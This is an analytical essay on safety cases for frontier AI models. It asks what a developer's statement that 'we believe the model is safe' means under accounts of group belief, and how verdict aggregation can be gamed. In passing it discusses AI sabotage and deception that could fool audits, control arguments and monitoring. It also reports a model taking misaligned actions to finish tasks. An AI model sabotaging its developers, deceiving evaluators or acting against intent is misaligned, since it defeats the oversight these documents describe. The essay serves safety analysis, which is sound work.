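# What it takes for an AI developer to believe its model is safe, and how safety cases should state their criteria

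## Safety claims and the documents that carry them

Developers of large AI models publish assessments of how dangerous their models are, and many of the findings are statements of belief. In February 2026, Anthropic reported on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, meaning roughly that it might act on its own against the people it works for. The company wrote, "We do not believe it has dangerous coherent goals" that would raise this risk. It also denied that the model deceives well enough to invalidate the company's evidence, and it put the overall risk at "Very low but not negligible".

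It is not obvious who believes that the risk from Opus 4.6 is very low. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) had used much the same words a few months earlier, writing "we conclude" that the risk is very low. That "we" could mean the four people who signed the report, those four and the two colleagues who reviewed it internally, or the company that published it. The evidence for Opus 4.6 is easier to identify, since Anthropic listed internal monitoring, security controls and audits that look for dangerous goals. But the audits would be worthless if the model could fool the auditors, so Anthropic also had to address deception. The standard, "very low", has no number attached, so two readers could agree about every test result and still disagree about whether the risk meets it.

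Engineers in nuclear power, aviation and defence have long used safety cases to set out who claims what, on what evidence and to what standard.

### What a safety case contains

Much of the writing on safety cases for AI starts from a British military definition. In the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), the current issue of Defence Standard 00-056, a safety case is "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", and it must amount to a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a product, service or system "is safe for a given application in a given environment". The standard defines "safe" as freedom from "unacceptable or intolerable levels of harm", so a safe system can still hurt people if the level of harm is tolerable. The ministry reserves that judgement for an "accountable person", someone with the authority to make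 executive decisions about safety. The contractor who builds the system writes the case but cannot declare the risk tolerable, whereas an AI developer that assesses its own model and then releases it does both.

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) say in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that the burden of proof lies with the developer, so the reader should presume that the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. They also say that the conclusion must concern an outcome. "We tested the model with the best available methods" is not enough, because it describes a procedure and could be true of a dangerous model.

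The main parts of a safety case are claims, evidence and argument. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, and the top-level claim is the one the whole case must establish. Evidence includes test results, operating records and expert judgement. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the lower claims, and from those to the top-level claim. Writers on safety cases also include defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the reasoning that connects them.

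Suppose a developer wants to offer a model, M, on its website for six months, and worries that someone with no technical training could use it to shut down a hospital's computer network.

| | Claim | Support | A possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | During the six months, M will not enable an untrained user to shut down a hospital network. | Claims 2, 3 and 4 together | Any defeater of claims 2, 3 or 4 |
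| 2 | M could enable this only if it could do at least one of five listed tasks. | A red team, whose job is to think like attackers, worked out the routes and what each requires. | The team missed a route. |
| 3 | M cannot do any of the five tasks. | M failed every attempt in testing, even after extra training on the tasks. | The testers used an earlier version of M. |
| 4 | M will still be unable to do them in six months' time, whatever software users build around it. | Such software has brought only small gains so far. | Somebody publishes a much better tool. |

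Claim 1 follows deductively from claims 2 to 4, so any doubt about it must come from those claims or what supports them. Claim 3, for example, is false if a tester gets M to complete one of the tasks. If the scoring program recorded successes as failures, the claim may still be true, but the test results don't support it. If the testers did everything properly but used last month's version of M, the results are good evidence about a different model, and the inference from them to the claim fails.

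The example follows a structure that *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out for arguments of this type. The paper identifies the red team as a weak point. No team is likely to think of every strategy, so the developer has to show, with separate evidence, that its team is at least competitive with real attackers.

The Ministry of Defence has a related term, "counter-evidence", for evidence that could refute a safety claim, and it requires contractors to use engineering methods capable of detecting it. The requirement matters because passing a test supports a safety claim only if the system could have failed it. Counter-evidence does not always defeat a safety case, but someone has to answer it. In its 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model than Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it had observed the model's willingness to take misaligned actions (actions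 contrary to what its developers intend) to finish difficult tasks. The company said it did not believe that this tendency "implies a significantly elevated risk" of seriously harmful behaviour, but that claim also needs support.

### Four lines of argument

Claims 2 to 4 make up an inability argument, one of four types that Clymer and colleagues distinguish:

- An inability argument holds that the model lacks the capability to cause the harm in any realistic setting.
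- A control argument holds that the model could not cause the harm given the measures around it, such as monitoring or restricted access.
- A trustworthiness argument holds that the model could cause the harm but reliably behaves as its developers intend.
- A deference argument holds that AI advisers at least as credible as human decision-makers judge the model to be safe.

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down this list as models become more powerful, because each argument still holds at a level of capability where the one before it fails. In practice, developers combine the arguments. Anthropic's sentence about Opus 4.6 combines a trustworthiness claim (no dangerous goals) with an inability claim (not good enough at deception). The first claim depends on the second, because a model that was good enough at deception could hide dangerous goals from an audit.

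### From reactors to language models

The UK nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the 1957 Windscale reactor fire. The change was part of a move away from regulation by detailed rules, as Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) recount in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*. The regulator would set goals, and the operator, who knew the plant best, would argue that it had met them. Offshore oil and gas followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and the railways after fatal accidents in the same period. Industries have adopted safety cases largely because the method looks sensible, but it has always had critics. Habli and colleagues concede that robust evidence of its effectiveness as a regulatory tool is lacking. They also concede that a safety case can decay into paperwork, a danger highlighted by the review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in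 2006.

In 2024, researchers began applying the idea of a safety case to the most capable general-purpose AI models. Clymer and colleagues published their framework in March, and Buhl, Sett and colleagues followed in October. AISI, a UK government body now called the AI Security Institute, announced a programme of safety case "sketches" and noted that two developers had already included the idea in their plans. Anthropic planned "affirmative cases" for a future class of more dangerous models, and Google DeepMind planned a "safety case with red team validation". AISI acknowledged that nobody could yet write a full case for models much more advanced than those available then. Later, *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, listed unsolved problems, including how to specify the top-level claim and how to quantify confidence in an argument.

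### System cards, risk reports and safety frameworks

Developers rarely publish anything under the title "safety case". Their claims are spread over three kinds of document, which commit them to different things.

In a system card, released alongside a model, the developer reports its test results and usually draws a short conclusion. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic (2026) reported evaluations on chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and misalignment, and concluded that catastrophic risks from deployment "remain low given our current mitigations". Some conclusions rest on comparison with a model the developer has already assessed. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, Anthropic reasoned that the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had assessed as posing very low alignment risk, and that it showed no new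 properties of concern. This approach saves work, but its conclusion can be no sounder than the earlier assessment. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that by mid-August Anthropic had raised its broad estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

A risk report, in which the developer argues for an overall level of risk, often across several models, is the nearest thing to a published safety case. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight numbered claims about misalignment. Claim 1 is that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do harm unnoticed. Claim 3 is that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is "very unlikely". Claim 5 is that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from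 other kinds of misalignment. Together, these claims combine inability, trustworthiness and control in a single argument. The report also includes Claude's own review of the assessment, though this is very different from a safety case that relies on what the AI says.

In this report, Anthropic supports claim 3 with four subclaims. In each, it judges such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger verdict depends on combining them. That works if the four bodies of evidence are reasonably independent, but much less well if one mistake could undermine several of them. Anthropic also lists limitations, and the first, that "Models might have stronger covert capabilities than we believe", is a defeater for claim 1.

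A safety framework is a policy in which a developer states in advance which capabilities will trigger which safeguards, for all its models. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. A framework cannot be wrong in the way a risk report is when it understates the risk, but the company can break it, or follow it faithfully and still do harm because it set the thresholds badly. Buhl, Sett and colleagues therefore hold that a safety case must show that the developer followed its framework and explain why following it keeps the risk acceptable.

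### Belief, acceptance, credence and assertion

All these documents rest on some version of "we believe it is safe", which can mean four different things. To believe a statement is to take it to be true. Belief responds to evidence, and a person cannot decide to believe something because a launch date is near. To accept a statement is to treat it as true for the purpose of acting, which a person can decide to do. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. To assert a statement publicly is to tell other people that it is true and invite them to rely on it.

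Someone can believe that a model is safe without accepting or asserting that it is. For example, an evaluator who has worked with a model for months may be convinced that it is safe, but keep it locked down and announce nothing because two required tests are still running.

A person can accept a safety claim without believing it. For example, a release manager may suspect that the safety board has made a mistake but still plan the launch as though the model were safe, because the board's verdict binds him. The Ministry of Defence's rules allow for this. An engineer may think a risk intolerable, but the judgement belongs to the accountable person.

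Someone can believe that a model is safe without being as confident as a safety criterion requires. A researcher who is 99.5 per cent confident that a model will cause no catastrophe while it is deployed would say that she believes it is safe. But Clymer and colleagues give 0.1 per cent as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe, and her remaining doubt is five times that. Buhl, Sett and colleagues use a far stricter figure in their illustrative case, where a risk becomes unacceptable at one chance in ten million per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Someone 99.9 per cent sure that no such event will happen this year is still ten thousand times over the limit, though in ordinary life that much confidence is more than enough to count as belief. Everyone at a developer can therefore sincerely say "we believe the model is safe" without establishing that it meets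 the criterion.

Someone can assert that a model is safe without any of the other three. For example, a spokesperson might read "we believe the model is safe" from a prepared text without having seen the test results or formed an opinion about them.

A developer can sincerely believe a safety claim without having warrant for it, meaning adequate evidence that has been properly gathered and weighed. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section on automated research and development in Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report*, which argued that the catastrophic risk was very low. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR wrote that it did not think the report "adequately supports its conclusion". Even if METR is right, the conclusion could be true and Anthropic could sincerely believe it.

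The February report also had a gap that Anthropic did not know about. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company had not considered the platforms on which contractors converse with its models as a source of risk, and protective filters were not running there. In August Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". It thought the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, but it changed the rating because it thought other gaps of the same sort had probably become more likely. The correction does not imply that anyone was insincere in February.

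Most of these examples concern individuals, but system cards and risk reports are written on behalf of a company. A company can clearly accept a statement, by approving a launch based on it, and assert one, by publishing it. It is harder to attribute a belief or credence to a company, because the staff who know the evidence may disagree, and philosophers dispute whether a group can hold a belief over and above the beliefs of its members.

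## What it is for an organisation to believe something

Philosophers who work on collective intentionality have mostly rejected the common view that organisations do not believe anything and that talk of their beliefs is a useful fiction. Tollefsen gives two reasons for this in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality*. People hold tobacco companies responsible for what they did intentionally, and they mean this literally. Attributing beliefs to groups also helps people explain and predict what the groups do, though Tollefsen concedes that false theories sometimes do that too. Jennifer Lackey argues in *The Epistemology of Groups* that groups must have beliefs because they lie, and nobody can lie without having beliefs. Ball, in *Critical Notice*, finds this argument compelling once he has tidied it up.

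If that is right, some condition must separate the organisations that believe a given statement from those that don't. Philosophers have proposed several. Suppose a developer with 400 staff is about to release a model, M. Under the company's rules, a release board of ten people decides whether M is safe enough, and nobody else has a vote. Tomorrow the company will publish the sentence "We believe M is safe". Accounts of group belief differ on what would make that sentence true.

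### Counting the members

On the summative account, a group believes a statement if and only if all or most of its members believe it. A company that says it believes "M is safe" is then reporting its members' opinions, and a survey could settle whether the report is true.

But a survey has to specify whose beliefs it counts. Pettigrew (2022), in *Believing is said of groups in many ways*, compares two sentences about Russia. Someone who says that in 1916 Russia believed Rasputin was evil is talking about the Russian people. Someone who says that Russia went into the Brest-Litovsk negotiations of 1917 expecting milder German demands is talking about a few diplomats. The developer's "we" is ambiguous in the same way. It could mean all 400 staff, many of whom work in sales or payroll and have never seen a test result, or it could mean the ten people on the board. If 350 of the staff think M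 is safe but seven of the board do not, the developer's sentence is true if "we" means the staff but false if it means the board.

The survey also needs a threshold. Pettigrew thinks a bare majority is often too few, and that the right proportion depends on what the listener will do with the answer. If a nurse is 70 per cent confident that a patient is well enough for an operation, Pettigrew would tell a curious friend that the nurse believes it, but he would not tell the surgeon so. He would treat a group in which 70 per cent of the members believe something the same way. He also suspects that the opinions of the remaining members matter. If seven of ten board members think M is safe, the case for a group belief is stronger when the other three are undecided than when they think M is dangerous.

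Margaret Gilbert, the summative account's best-known critic, argues that it fails whatever population or threshold we choose. Tollefsen recounts her examples in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In one, everyone in a philosophy department privately thinks it immoral to eat meat, but each keeps quiet for fear of the others. It would be odd to say that the department believes this. Requiring that the members know of each other's belief would deal with this example, but not with another of Gilbert's. A company's dress code committee and its phone system committee have exactly the same members, all of whom openly think spandex unsuitable for the office. The dress code committee may well have a view about spandex, while the phone system committee has none. Likewise, if the developer's ten board members also make up its catering committee, the catering committee does not believe that M is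 safe, whatever the ten think.

Gilbert also argues that a group can believe something that none of its members believes, as when politicians under pressure from constituents vote for a ban that none of them personally favours. Lackey writes in *Group Belief* that philosophers widely hold that members' beliefs are neither necessary nor sufficient for a group's belief, but she opposes this view.

### Adopting a view together

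Gilbert's own proposal is the joint acceptance account. A group believes that p if and only if each member has openly expressed willingness to accept p jointly with the others, and this is common knowledge among them (everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on). As before, members can accept p without believing it.

The case for this account rests on examples like one Lackey gives in *Group belief*, an Oxford University Press blog post. The members of a philosophy department agree that Jane Smith is the most qualified applicant to their graduate programme, although none of them thinks so and they all think she is the applicant the administration is most likely to approve. The department then announces that she is the most qualified, defends the choice to administrators and works hard to recruit her. The natural explanation for these actions is that the department believes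 she is the most qualified.

On this account, the developer believes M is safe once the ten board members have openly agreed to let "M is safe" stand as their view. Some or all of them may have private doubts, so the published sentence is not evidence of what the ten individuals think. The agreement places them under an obligation. If a board member later tells a journalist that M is dangerous, without adding that she is speaking personally, the other nine have a right to rebuke her, and she cannot cancel the agreement on her own.

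Gilbert designed her account for small groups such as reading clubs, and most of the developer's 400 staff have never expressed willingness to accept anything about M. To cover larger groups, Raimo Tuomela amended the account so that the deciding role belongs to operative members, the people whose positions give them authority over the group's view. The other members tacitly go along, or at least ought to. In the running case, the operative members are the ten people on the board. Tollefsen objects that the amended account is circular, because it requires the operative members to accept p "as the view of" the group, and a group's view seems to be the same thing as its belief.

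### Internal states, conduct and rules

Another way to approach the question is to look at how the organisation works, and to let its members believe what they like.

On the functionalist account, a group believes that p if and only if its internal states are related to one another, and to its actions, in such a way that the group counts as an agent and one of the states plays the role of a belief that p. A state with that role is produced by evidence and, together with the agent's goals, produces action. Pettigrew gives the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose committees turn evidence into findings and pass them to further committees, which combine them into the view that the panel publishes. Suppose a developer's register has the entry "M: safe for release" for a model M. If test results determine the entry, and the entry determines whether engineers may deploy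 M, then the entry plays the role of a belief. If the entry would still read "safe" after M had failed every test, it seems to be only a label.

A group can then believe things that have not occurred to any of its members. Ball imagines an organisation with a written policy for some rare situation. The policy's author has left and nobody now working there has a view on what to do, but the policy would guide their action as soon as they looked it up. He suggests that looking it up is like an individual's recalling something. Nagel (2023), in *New frontiers in epistemic evaluation*, thinks that Google knows where she had dinner on the first night of a conference. She searched for the restaurant, navigated there with Google's maps and stayed for about 90 minutes, and Google's services have treated her differently since, though she doubts that any employee has a belief about her dinner. Examples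 like hers matter for AI developers because they automate much of their monitoring. If a monitoring program classes M's behaviour as suspicious and cuts M's access to the company's code, the company believes, in a functional sense, that M is unsafe, even if nobody on the board knows what has happened.

On the interpretivist account, a group believes that p if and only if attributing that belief to it best explains and predicts what it does. The group doesn't need an identifiable internal state that represents p. Pettigrew imagines a university whose pay and promotion procedures treat women's labour as worth less than men's. Nobody there holds that opinion, and perhaps no committee's papers contain it, but the university acts as if it believed this. Similarly, if the developer publishes "We believe M is safe" but forbids its own engineers to run M on any machine connected to the internet,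 the belief that M is dangerous explains its conduct better. But conduct is often ambiguous. A developer that releases M in a hurry, with few safeguards, may believe M is safe, or it may think M is risky and care more about revenue.

Pettigrew adds a rule-based account, on which a group believes that p if and only if the rules by which groups of its kind form beliefs yield p when applied to the case. In his example, every member of a jury has seen conclusive evidence of the defendant's guilt, but the judge rules it inadmissible. The jurors would think him innocent without that evidence, so they set it aside as instructed and acquit. Pettigrew thinks it correct to say that the jury believes the defendant is innocent, though every juror believes he is guilty. He also denies that the jury is functioning as an agent here, because it receives evidence that plays no part in what it does.

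The developer could be in the same position as the jury. Suppose its safety framework counts a model as safe if it stays below set scores on five listed tests, and M does. The night before the decision, an engineer shows the board M doing something alarming on a task that isn't on the list. All ten members now think M is dangerous, but the framework doesn't take the demonstration into account, so by the company's rules M is safe, and the company believes that it is. This result is much harder to accept than the jury's, because courts exclude evidence to treat defendants fairly, and a developer owes no such fairness to a model.

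An organisation's official rules can also differ from its practice. Pettigrew describes a hiring committee of three who rank four candidates. Caleb comes third on every list, and the committee agrees to present him as the best candidate because he is the only one whom nobody ranked last. But suppose the official rule was to add up each candidate's rankings and choose the lowest total. Agnes, with two first places and a fourth, has a total of 6, and Caleb has 9. The committee then believes that Agnes is best if its official rule determines what it believes, but that Caleb is best if the procedure it followed does. There is the same uncertainty about what a developer believes when its rules require a written report from its security team but its board accepts a phone call.

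### Lackey's two conditions

Lackey wants a group's belief to depend on what its members believe, but not on that alone. Dunn, in *The Epistemology of Groups*, a review of her book, quotes her Group Agent Account, which has two clauses. A group believes that p if and only if:

1. a significant percentage of its operative members believe that p, and
2. adding together the bases of their beliefs that p gives a set of beliefs that is "not substantively incoherent".

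The bases of a belief are a person's reasons for holding it. If eight of the ten board members think M is safe, and all eight rely on the same test results, the developer believes M is safe. Lackey does not require unanimity, so a lone sceptic would not prevent this. If all ten have agreed to call M safe but only one thinks it is, the developer does not believe it. The opinions of the other 390 staff do not directly affect what the developer believes.

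The company's structure therefore matters. Ball imagines a group in two situations, with the same members holding the same opinions. In the first, the chief executive believes that p and a junior employee disbelieves it. In the second, the two have swapped jobs. The group may believe that p in the first situation but not the second. Ball also doubts that a sharp line separates operative members from everyone else, since influence comes in degrees. At an AI developer, a safety researcher with no vote may write the memo that the board always follows, and it is not obvious that her opinion should count for nothing.

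Hyska (2023) points out in *On Group Lies and Lying to Oneself* that, on Lackey's account, a company can also be wrong about its own beliefs. Suppose that all ten board members have privately concluded from the same test that M is dangerous, but each assumes that the other nine think it is safe. By Lackey's two clauses, the company believes that M is dangerous, but it also believes that it believes M is safe. It could publish "We believe M is safe" while every board member is convinced that the sentence accurately reports the board's opinion.

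### The argument from lies

Lackey's main argument against joint acceptance uses a slightly fictionalised version of the cigarette company Philip Morris. In Oxford University Press's post, she supposes that every board member accepts the scientific evidence that smoking is addictive and linked to lung cancer. Because of the money at stake, they openly and jointly adopt the official position that smoking is neither highly addictive nor bad for people's health, and the company prints this in its advertising. Everyone would call that a lie. But a group lies only if it states what it believes to be false, and on the joint acceptance account the company now believes that smoking is harmless, so it is stating its sincere belief.

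The developer's board could do the same. Its ten members might read a test report and conclude that M is dangerous but, because a large customer is waiting, agree that the board's view is that M is safe. If Gilbert is right, "We believe M is safe" would then be true. On Lackey's account it would be a lie, provided the ten have compatible reasons for thinking M dangerous and the company intends to deceive.

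Nagel mentions that defenders of joint acceptance might add a condition about evidence. They could, for example, require members to think their procedure is likely to reach the truth. The cigarette board would fail this condition. So would the department that admitted Jane Smith, since it chose her for her chances with the administration. But cases like hers were the reason for adopting the account.

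Lackey thinks her argument defeats every account on which a group can believe what its members do not. She applies it, for example, to premise-based voting, where a group votes on each premise and then draws the conclusion, whether or not most members believe it. Dunn agrees with her about joint acceptance but replies that the argument does not generalise. The cigarette company can avoid lying because it can choose what it believes. Suppose instead that a group has a fixed rule for combining its members' opinions. The group adopted the rule because it sincerely thought the rule was reliable, and its charter forbids any change. The inputs are the members' actual beliefs, which they cannot choose, so the group cannot choose to believe whatever it would like to say, though it can still believe something that no member does.

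Dunn's reply gives a developer a reason to fix its procedure before it sees the test results. A board that can rewrite the procedure afterwards can choose what the company believes. However, the reply depends on the inputs being beliefs, and most boards work with votes. Hyska lists voting among the actions that members can control strategically. If the ten can vote "safe" while thinking "dangerous", fixing the procedure won't ensure that the verdict reflects what they believe.

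Pettigrew considers the reply that a company's official rules would never permit a board to adopt a convenient falsehood. He thinks this doesn't solve the problem, because the company writes its own rules. He concedes that it could write rules that permit this, and that in one sense it would then believe cigarette smoke is harmless, but he denies that this would excuse it. He compares the company to a host who is pouring a guest a drink when a housemate's message appears on his phone. The visible part warns that one of the bottles in the fridge contains white spirit. The host doesn't open the message to find out which, and the guest becomes seriously ill. The host did not know that the drink was harmful, but he is liable because he arranged not to find out. A company is liable in the same way if its procedures for learning about dangers are inadequate, whether by design or by accident. A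 developer that never tests M for a dangerous ability may sincerely believe that M lacks it, but it is still to blame if M turns out to have it.

Lackey's account is open to manipulation too. Nagel imagines Philip Morris adding men to its board who have never heard that smoking is harmful, and paying some of the old members to leave. Once enough members believe that smoking is harmless, the company believes it too and may no longer be lying, but it is just as responsible as before. A developer could do the same by appointing optimists to its release board and moving the worried members to an advisory panel.

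Hyska finds another gap in Lackey's account. At a press conference, a drug company's spokesperson is asked whether an opioid pill is safe if someone crushes it. The spokesperson guesses that the company thinks so and says yes, but the board knows from confidential tests that it isn't. Lackey holds that a lie requires an intention to deceive, and on many theories a group has an intention only if its members do. The board members didn't know that the question would come up, so on those theories they had no intention to deceive anyone about it and the company has not lied, even if one executive deliberately kept the spokesperson ignorant.

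The argument from lies is a serious objection to joint acceptance as an account of what a safety statement should report, because readers want to know whether the evidence convinced the people who saw it. It gives much weaker support to Lackey's alternative. In Nagel's example, packing the board changes what the company believes but not its responsibility, so, as she suggests, judgements about responsibility are an uncertain guide to what belief is.

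### Agreement for conflicting reasons

Now suppose that all ten board members sincerely think M will not sabotage the company's work. Five think M is incapable of sabotage because it failed at every sabotage task in testing, though some of its behaviour suggests to them that it would try if it could. The other five think M could easily do it and that the tests did not bring out its full abilities, but they trust M because they think it is well aligned. The two halves of the board agree on the conclusion but disagree about M's abilities and its goals.

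Lackey calls a group's state "base fragile" when the reasons of one significant part of the membership conflict with those of another. Under the coherence clause of her account, such a group has no belief. Dunn explains her two grounds for this. First, it may be unclear how new evidence bears on the supposed belief. If better testers get M to complete an act of sabotage, the five who relied on its incapacity should now think it dangerous, while the five who trust its goals expected the result and are unmoved. It is then unclear whether the board's belief has lost its support. Second, a group must be able to use its beliefs in planning. Agreeing that M is safe does not settle what the board should monitor, since the half that relies on incapacity will want to retest M's skills after every upgrade, while the half that relies on alignment will want to look for changes in its goals.

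Dunn replies that both difficulties also arise when members' reasons differ without conflicting. He imagines national security advisers who all think a foreign country is at no significant risk of chaos. Some rely mainly on good economic indicators and others on good political ones. Their reasons are coherent, so on Lackey's account the advisers have a group belief. But if the economy worsens while politics stays calm, it is just as unclear whether they still have that belief, and they would make different contingency plans. So either these difficulties do not prevent group belief, or groups rarely believe anything.

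Pettigrew goes further and defends group belief even where the members' reasons conflict. In his example, half of the scientists in a field believe theory T1 because they think it is simpler than its rival, though it explains less, and that simplicity matters more. The other half believe T1 because they think it is less simple but explains more, and that explanation matters more. The field funds research that makes sense only if T1 is true, teaches T1 from its textbooks and hires people with the mathematics to work on it. Pettigrew thinks the obvious explanation is that the scientific community believes T1. He also thinks such a belief can be evaluated, for example by checking how often the members' shared conclusion was true when they had divided in the same way in the past.

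Nagel thinks a group can still hold a belief when its members' reasons for it conflict, though the belief may be irrational. She describes an anti-vaccination group whose members all believe that a certain vaccine does not prevent serious illness. Half of them think the disease is serious and the vaccine useless, and the other half think the disease is trivial. The shared belief still predicts what the group will do, and the group may expel members who deny it. Individuals also hold beliefs for conflicting reasons, and we still count these as beliefs.

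The most damaging counterexample to Lackey's account comes from an earlier blog post by Pettigrew, also called *Believing is said of groups in many ways*. A tobacco company has a board of eleven, all of whom believe that tobacco causes cancer. Six correctly remember from the scientific literature that a chemical A in tobacco is to blame and that tobacco contains no chemical B. The other five wrongly believe that B is to blame and that tobacco contains no A. The board announces that tobacco does not cause cancer. This is surely a lie, and Lackey's account was meant to count such cases as lies. But her coherence clause means that the company has no belief about whether tobacco causes cancer, because the members' reasons conflict, so on her account it did not lie. A developer could escape the charge of lying in the same way if its ten board members all thought M dangerous, for incompatible reasons,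 and published the opposite.

Nagel's diagnosis therefore seems better. The divided board believes M is safe, but on bad grounds. How bad the grounds are depends on what each half thinks about the other's reasons. If the five who rely on incapacity have no opinion about M's goals, and the five who rely on alignment have no opinion about its abilities, the board resembles Dunn's security advisers, and the two sets of reasons may even reinforce each other. In the conflicting version, each half thinks the other is wrong about the facts. If the company then wrote that M is both incapable of sabotage and well aligned, it would be publishing a claim that nobody on the board believes.

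### Whether groups only accept

K. Brad Wray, Anthonie Meijers and Tuomela hold that groups never believe anything and only accept. Tollefsen sets out the four differences on which Wray relies in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy:

- People can accept what they do not believe, but cannot believe what they do not accept.
- Acceptance often results from considering one's goals.
- Belief is a disposition to feel that something is true.
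- Belief is involuntary, whereas acceptance is voluntary.

The convinced evaluator who still keeps a model locked down seems to be a counterexample to Wray's claim that nobody can believe what they do not accept. The other differences between belief and acceptance fit the release board well. The board chooses when to decide, it decides with commercial goals in view, and a company does not feel that anything is true. If Wray is right, "We believe M is safe" means that the company has decided to proceed as though M were safe.

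Gilbert replies that Wray and his allies take individual belief as the standard without arguing for it, and that group belief may be a distinct kind with its own features. Tollefsen argues that the inability to believe at will may be just a fact about human beings that need not hold for groups. Both replies may justify keeping the word "belief" for groups, but a group's statement of belief then loses much of what makes such statements informative. An engineer's "I believe it is safe" is informative because she could not have made herself believe it to meet a deadline. If a company can believe at will, readers learn no more from its "we believe" than they would from "we have decided".

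The acceptance view has its own difficulty with lies. If the cigarette company has no beliefs, its advertisements cannot contradict them. A defender could say that the company lies when it publishes what its operative members believe to be false, but then whether it lies depends on those members' beliefs, as Lackey wanted.

### What an outsider would check

Suppose a regulator or journalist wants to know whether the developer really believes M is safe. Depending on which account she uses, she will look at different evidence and risk a different mistake.

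| Account | What she would check | What could mislead her |
|---|---|---|
| Summative | A confidential survey of the staff or the board | Most of the people she asks have never seen the evidence |
| Joint acceptance | Minutes showing that the board openly agreed on the view | The board agreed for commercial reasons |
| Functionalist | Whether test results change the company's recorded verdict, and whether the verdict changes what engineers may do | Staff keep the record up to date but make the real decisions elsewhere |
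| Interpretivist | Spending, safeguards, access and other conduct | The company knows the risk and doesn't much care |
| Rule-based | The written procedure, and whether people followed it | The rules leave out the most worrying evidence |
| Group Agent Account | Private interviews with each board member about M and their reasons | The company chose board members who were already convinced |
| Acceptance only | Which plans and decisions rely on M's being safe, and why the board adopted that assumption | The plans look the same whether the board was convinced or in a hurry |

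The most useful check depends on what she would do with the answer. In *Believing is said of groups in many ways*, Pettigrew matches different kinds of corporate belief to different penalties. A fine suits a company where most of the board believed the opposite of what the company said, because the shareholders lose money and will put pressure on the board. If the company's rules and committees produced the belief that it publicly denied, it makes more sense to demand that the company change those rules and committees.

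Her choice also depends on access. From outside, she can observe some of the developer's conduct, and she can read its procedure if the developer has published it. She cannot see the minutes, follow a test result through the developer's records or interview the board in private unless the developer agrees or someone can compel the developer to allow it.

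## How staff judgements become a company verdict

On most accounts of group belief, a developer's beliefs depend at least partly on what some of its staff think. Staff often disagree, so the company needs a way to turn their opinions into one verdict. Two reasonable methods can produce opposite verdicts from the same opinions.

### Voting on the premises or on the conclusion

Suppose a developer asks three reviewers whether to release a model, M. Under the developer's rules, M is safe to release if and only if three premises are true: M lacks the dangerous capability, its safeguards hold, and the tests were adequate.

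| | M lacks the capability | The safeguards hold | The tests were adequate | M is safe to release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reviewer B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Reviewer C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes (2 to 1) | Yes (2 to 1) | Yes (2 to 1) | No (3 to 0) |

Under premise-based voting, the company infers from the three majorities that M is safe. If it instead asks the reviewers directly whether M is safe, they all say no. None of them has reasoned badly. Even if Reviewer C gave up her doubt about the tests, the reviewers would still vote two to one that M is not safe.

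Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma, or the doctrinal paradox, and Pettigrew credits it to a 1986 paper by Kornhauser and Sager.

A developer can easily end up with a premise-based procedure without choosing it. It makes sense to assign each lower claim in a safety case to the people who know most about it. The security engineers approve the claim about safeguards, the evaluators approve the claim about tests, and a manager who has collected all the approvals concludes that M is safe. Each approval may be the majority view of a team with a worried minority, and the manager doesn't have to ask anyone whether they believe the whole argument.

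This procedure has the advantage of giving the company reasons for its verdict, so if a safeguard fails next month, the company will know that the verdict no longer stands. But the result depends on how finely the company divides its claims. Suppose ten reviewers each doubt a different one of ten safeguards. If the company asks them whether all the safeguards hold, all ten say no. If it asks about each safeguard separately, every safeguard passes by nine votes to one. A developer that wants a favourable verdict can therefore get one by splitting up the claim that reviewers doubt.

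### A hundred testers

Pettigrew defends the premise-based verdict in an extreme case. A factory has 100 people who check the safety of its pencil sharpeners. They all watch the same 100 tests on a batch and agree that the batch is safe if and only if it passed every test. Each tester believes that the batch passed 99 of the tests but fails to believe that it passed the remaining one, which is a different test for each tester. So nobody believes that the batch is safe, although for each test, 99 of the testers believe that the batch passed it.

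Pettigrew thinks it is correct to say the group believes the batch is safe. He suggests that someone who asks for the group's view in this case mainly wants to know what the testers think about each test. Lackey would disagree, because she holds that a group cannot believe something none of its members believes.

Pettigrew's verdict seems right for pencil sharpeners. If testers overlook one pass in every 100, each tester will miss one on average across the 100 tests, even if the batch is safe. So we would expect a hundred scattered doubts from a safe batch. If the batch had failed test 37, nearly all the testers would have seen it fail.

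This reasoning works only because everyone watched the same tests. Suppose instead that 100 employees review M after a trial. Each reads a different hundredth of the logs, and all of them read a favourable summary of the trial. Each finds something in her part of the logs that makes her doubt one claim in the safety case, and each doubts a different claim. The votes are the same as in the factory, with 99 to 1 in favour of every claim. But the 99 who accept a claim haven't seen what worried their colleague, and they might well agree with her if they had. The company now has 100 reports of a problem, and it can dismiss them all under the premise-based procedure. The safety case fails if even one of the doubts is justified, and the chance of that may be high even if each doubt is small.

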